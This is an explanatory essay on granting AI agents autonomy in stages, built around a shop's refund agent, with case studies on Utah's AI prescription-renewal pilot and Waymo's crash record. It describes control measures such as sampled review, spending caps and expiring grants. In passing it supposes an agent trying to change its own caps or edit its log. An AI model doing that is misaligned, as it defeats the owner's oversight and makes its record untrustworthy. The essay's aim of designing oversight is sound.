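The company that sells the payment tool could also share the cost by paying for one thorough review of its spending caps and giving the results to every shop. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and transfers no evidence from one deployment to another. That makes sense for refund trials, because each shop has different customers and policies. It seems too strict for the code of a spending cap, as long as each shop checks that its own cap is switched on.

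### What safety engineers criticise

Critics have long said that people write safety cases to confirm a decision they have already made. In 2009, after the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to make reviewers concentrate on what could go wrong. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice.

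Clymer and colleagues responded by recommending both documents. The developer would write a safety case, independent experts would write a risk case, and the regulator would hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry had considered risk cases and rejected them. But they mostly object to a particular document, and having somebody look for flaws has wide support. AISI wants red teams and deliberate searches for counter-arguments, and the DeepMind reviewers wrote three counter-cases of their own. The shop's owner could offer the accountant a bonus for every undeserved refund the accountant gets from a test copy of the agent.

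AI makes it easier to produce a convincing document that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring the decision-maker to show that they can explain the safety case, use it to predict what will happen, challenge it and revise it. For example, the owner should be able to say what the agent will do if the courier's system goes down. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them out.

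Another criticism is that a model with no defined use can't easily be shown to be safe. Engineers assess whether a system is safe in a particular setting, but a general-purpose model can be used in almost any setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, argue that such models can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context. Buhl and colleagues accept that broad use makes safety harder to show, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications. The refund agent's case already covers a specific application, which gives its owner a good reason not to rely on a developer's general statement that a model is safe.

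Feakins and colleagues also criticize AI developers for concentrating on testing finished models. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it doesn't crash in tests. Buhl and colleagues agree that developers should start the safety case during design and maintain it after release. The shop can't influence how a developer trains the model, but it can draft the case before building the agent. If the owner finds that no affordable test could support a sub-claim, they can remove a tool or lower a cap while that is still easy.

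Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Safety cases are also harder to apply to agents because, as Dykstra observes, traditional ones assume that the system is fairly stable and that people manage changes to it. The refund agent's case is supposed to last three months, but a new refund policy or an update to the model could undermine it within a week.

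## When should autonomy be widened, narrowed or withdrawn?

The shop's safety case describes one agent at one point in time. Suppose the owner approves it on 1 November. By January the model's provider has released an update, the shop has started selling furniture, and customers have worked out that refunds arrive within seconds. The agent's job has changed without anyone deciding to change it, and the trials that the clerk graded in October covered only the old job. A grant of autonomy therefore needs a list of changes that reopen the decision, and an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed.

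*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends that security teams keep a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be harmful or hard to reverse. Each row names the person responsible for the agent, the point where a person can approve or undo its actions, the harm that remains possible, and the events and date that will prompt a review of its autonomy. The team sets autonomy separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a real message. Many organisations keep no such record. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

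### What each change undoes

A change rarely makes all the evidence useless, so the owner can usually renew only part of it.

| What changes | Example | Evidence to renew | Evidence that mostly still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases an update | Refund trials; tests with hidden instructions | The clerk's measured miss rate |
| Harness | The software starts condensing long conversations | Trials on long claims | Tests of the payment company's caps |
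| Tools | The agent can now send gift cards | The list of what its login can reach; cap tests; log matching | Trials on ordinary card refunds |
| Users | Customers share a phrase that gets refunds | The error rate; tests with persistent attackers | Tests of the caps |
| Setting | The shop starts selling furniture | Trials on furniture claims | Trials on the older products |

When the shop adds furniture, the clerk can approve furniture refunds for a few weeks while the agent keeps handling the rest. A new model affects every decision, so the whole agent should go back to an earlier stage. It may get through the stages faster because the shop can rerun its old test claims automatically. If the new model is much more capable, the owner should also repeat the attempts to get around the caps.

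The expiry date matters most for a hosted model, which its provider can change without the shop noticing. A three-month limit would match the safety case. If nobody renews the grant by then, the payment system should require the clerk's approval again, so that a forgotten grant doesn't run indefinitely. The owner should avoid an expiry date just after Christmas, when a lapse would leave the clerk with the longest queue of the year.

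### A staged path for the refund agent

The agent can start without affecting real accounts and take on more as evidence accumulates. The numbers below suit this shop's tolerance of 0.2% wrong refunds and would differ elsewhere.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to enter | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real effect | The agent proposes decisions on real claims; the clerk decides without seeing them | A written refund policy; correct answers on old claims | The owner stops the trial if the agent attempts anything outside its task |
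| Approval of each refund | The agent prepares the refund; the clerk approves it before any money leaves | At most two wrong proposals in 628 | Wrong proposals on more than 1% of a week's claims |
| Sampled review | The agent pays; the clerk checks 100 random decisions the next day | 1,497 correct refunds, drawn from several weeks and regraded by a second person; working caps and logs | Two wrong decisions in one day's sample; a payment with no log entry |
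| Unsupervised within limits | The agent pays; software checks totals hourly; the clerk checks 30 random decisions a day | At most one wrong decision in four weeks of samples; a check that finds planted faults | Three wrong decisions in a week's samples; a failed cap test; an expired grant |

The agent already acts without supervision during sampled review, so the caps have to work before that stage begins. The owner could start the stage with refunds of $10 or less.

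If two wrong decisions in a sample of 100 are enough to send an agent back, an agent that gets 0.2% wrong will trigger the rule by chance on about 1.7% of days, or roughly once every two months. If the agent deteriorates until it gets 2% wrong, the rule has a 60% chance of catching it on any one day and an 84% chance within two days. In two days it would issue about 40 wrong refunds, worth at most $2,000. A false alarm means some extra work for the clerk, so the owner can narrow the grant on weaker evidence than it takes to widen it.

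Some events, such as an attempt by the agent to change its caps or edit its log, should end its autonomy immediately. The owner should then disable its login and cancel any refunds still waiting, because the clean record may no longer be genuine. A shop that has moved its clerk to another job can't easily go back to having a person approve every refund, so it also needs people on call or a policy of letting customers wait.

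### Authority that follows the evidence

A busy owner could easily forget which evidence depended on which conditions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that keeps track of this and adjusts the agent's authority as the evidence changes. Applied to the shop, it would work like this:

1. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, such as issuing refunds of up to $50.
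2. The software checks whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to the agent and its surroundings as they are now. Evidence counts only if it passes both checks.
3. The remaining evidence supports claims, such as "at most 0.2% of refunds are wrong".
4. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which can't exceed the ceiling.
5. Whenever that authority changes, in either direction, a version number goes up by one.
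6. A checkpoint at the payment system rejects any refund that the software authorised under an older version number.

An agent can lose authority even when nobody has found a fault, because valid evidence can stop being applicable. Suppose the shop replaces refund policy 12 with policy 13. The October trials remain valid because they are genuine and correctly graded, but they tested policy 12 and no longer apply. The claim about wrong refunds loses its support, so the agent may only propose refunds, not issue them. New trials under policy 13 would restore its authority.

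The version number lets the system catch actions that were authorised before a change in limits but haven't yet been carried out. In Shajari's example, the system authorises a trading agent's order under version 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. When the order reaches the checkpoint, the system rejects it, and the agent has to ask again under the smaller limit.

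Many changes have no effect on authority, because the process stops as soon as a step leaves the next one unchanged. Others affect it directly, such as when the owner lowers the ceiling. Shajari also counts learning as a change, so an agent that rewrites its own instructions or acquires new skills doesn't automatically keep the authority it earned before, even if it has improved.

Shajari tested the software only on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The software refused unauthorised actions, reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software follows its own rules in one field, and Shajari doesn't claim that it prevents harm or works in other fields.

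The design also relies on someone recording what each piece of evidence depends on. Summer Yue's email agent had worked well on a small test inbox. If nobody had recorded that the result depended on the inbox being small, the software would have kept counting that result as evidence after she connected the real one. An expiry date gives some protection against such omissions because it applies even if nobody foresaw the change.

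### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged grant of autonomy for an action much more dangerous than a refund. Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a contract signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

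The state later tightened the pilot's first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250. The state must also approve the move to the next phase.

This is a considerable improvement. The system covers about 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions in total would have averaged little more than one per drug. But if the groups follow the drug classes in the agreement, they may still be too broad. The agreement lists flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, in the same cardiovascular class as common cholesterol drugs. Most of the 250 renewals could be for the cholesterol drugs, leaving almost no evidence about how the system handles flecainide, which the state has since removed from the list. Even with no dangerous errors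 in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.2%, by the zero-failure bound.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor raises the figure to 97%. When the AI recommended against renewal, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. Slides for the medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

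These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah is stricter with newer pilots in which an AI system can start a treatment. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (cases that the system must always refuse or hand over) across hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event brings back full human review. Doctronic's system would miss the 95% threshold at 91% agreement and meet it at 97%, so the state has to decide in advance whether the second doctor's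 opinion counts.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's warning applies mainly to later phases.

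*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot had therefore produced no evidence about renewals that nobody checks first. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, and continuing beyond it requires a new decision by the state. That month Utah also approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

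Each month of delay could also harm someone if Doctronic's system gets medicine to people who would otherwise go without. The company's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. But about three months after the launch, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, since it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

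### Waymo's record, city by city

Driverless cars have a much longer record of unsupervised operation. Waymo had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, and the total has since reached 271 million. That record can inform each decision to expand.

| Area | Driverless miles through March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 million |
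| Los Angeles | 51.8 million |
| Austin | 15.8 million |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million |

The 94% reduction in serious crashes mentioned earlier means Waymo had about three such crashes over these miles, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, which is 306 fewer crashes according to EVwire.

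The record is much weaker for a single new city. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had none, according to figures in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no serious crashes. Waymo would need to drive about 13 million miles in Atlanta without one to rule out that level of danger with 95% confidence. Until then, the case for autonomy in Atlanta depends partly on results from other cities. It is reasonable to use those results, since a car that stops for pedestrians in Phoenix will probably stop for them in Atlanta, but Waymo's safety advantage has varied between cities.

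Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so the results don't cover freeways. Its city-by-city charts also leave out places with too few miles for a statistical comparison, where people know least about its safety.

Outsiders can't make the comparison for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American companies have to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage. Five crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record, depending on how far the fleet drove. The shop should likewise record wrong refunds as a share of all refunds, and keep separate figures for each new type of product.

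### How autonomy grows in practice

People using coding agents seldom go through stages like these. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users gave full automatic approval about twice as often as new users and also interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and that on complex tasks the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

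For reversible work, this is a fairly sensible way to learn. A programmer who has used an agent for 750 sessions has seen many of its mistakes and may know when to step in. But the programmer may not have checked most of the results, so those sessions don't count as 750 graded trials. Full automatic approval also covers every class of action at once, so a programmer who gained confidence by watching the agent edit files also lets it delete them.

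Trust gained this way has no expiry date either. When a new model replaces the old one, a user can leave automatic approval on without testing the new one. The shop could also move to unsupervised refunds without anyone deciding to, if the clerk gradually stopped opening the order history because the agent was usually right.

Interruptions would be more useful if people recorded the reasons for them. If the clerk stops the agent five times in a week, and four of the cases involve split deliveries, the owner can withdraw the agent's permission to handle split deliveries unsupervised and leave its other permissions unchanged.

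### When nothing seems to go wrong

A month without complaints could mean that the agent is good, that it handled few claims, or that nobody could have noticed its mistakes. About three months into the Utah pilot, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring with doctors approving every renewal, but a patient who stays on an outdated drug may never realise anything is wrong. If 10 patients were harmed this way and each case had a 5% chance of being reported, there would be a 60% chance of no reports.

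The same status report mentions that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but three months of waiting for complaints had not revealed what the testers found.

Before relying on a period with no reported mistakes, the shop can plant some wrong decisions to test how many the clerk catches. Suppose the clerk checks 700 random decisions in a week and finds nothing wrong. If the clerk notices every mistake, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.4%. But if the clerk caught only five of 20 planted mistakes, the real rate could be as high as 1.7%, or 17 wrong refunds a day.

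No single check will find every problem. Sampling can reveal wrong decisions, but it may miss an attacker who succeeds twice a month. Matching the log against the payment company's records finds unlogged payments but doesn't show whether a refund was deserved. Customers will report refunds that never arrived, and the owner can look for attacks by counting repeated claims from the same person. The clerk needs testing as well, because a week with few reported errors may mean that a tired clerk missed them.

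When the grant comes up for renewal, the owner should ask how many of the planted mistakes the shop found, as well as how many real ones. If nobody planted any, the agent should go back to sampled review until somebody has.
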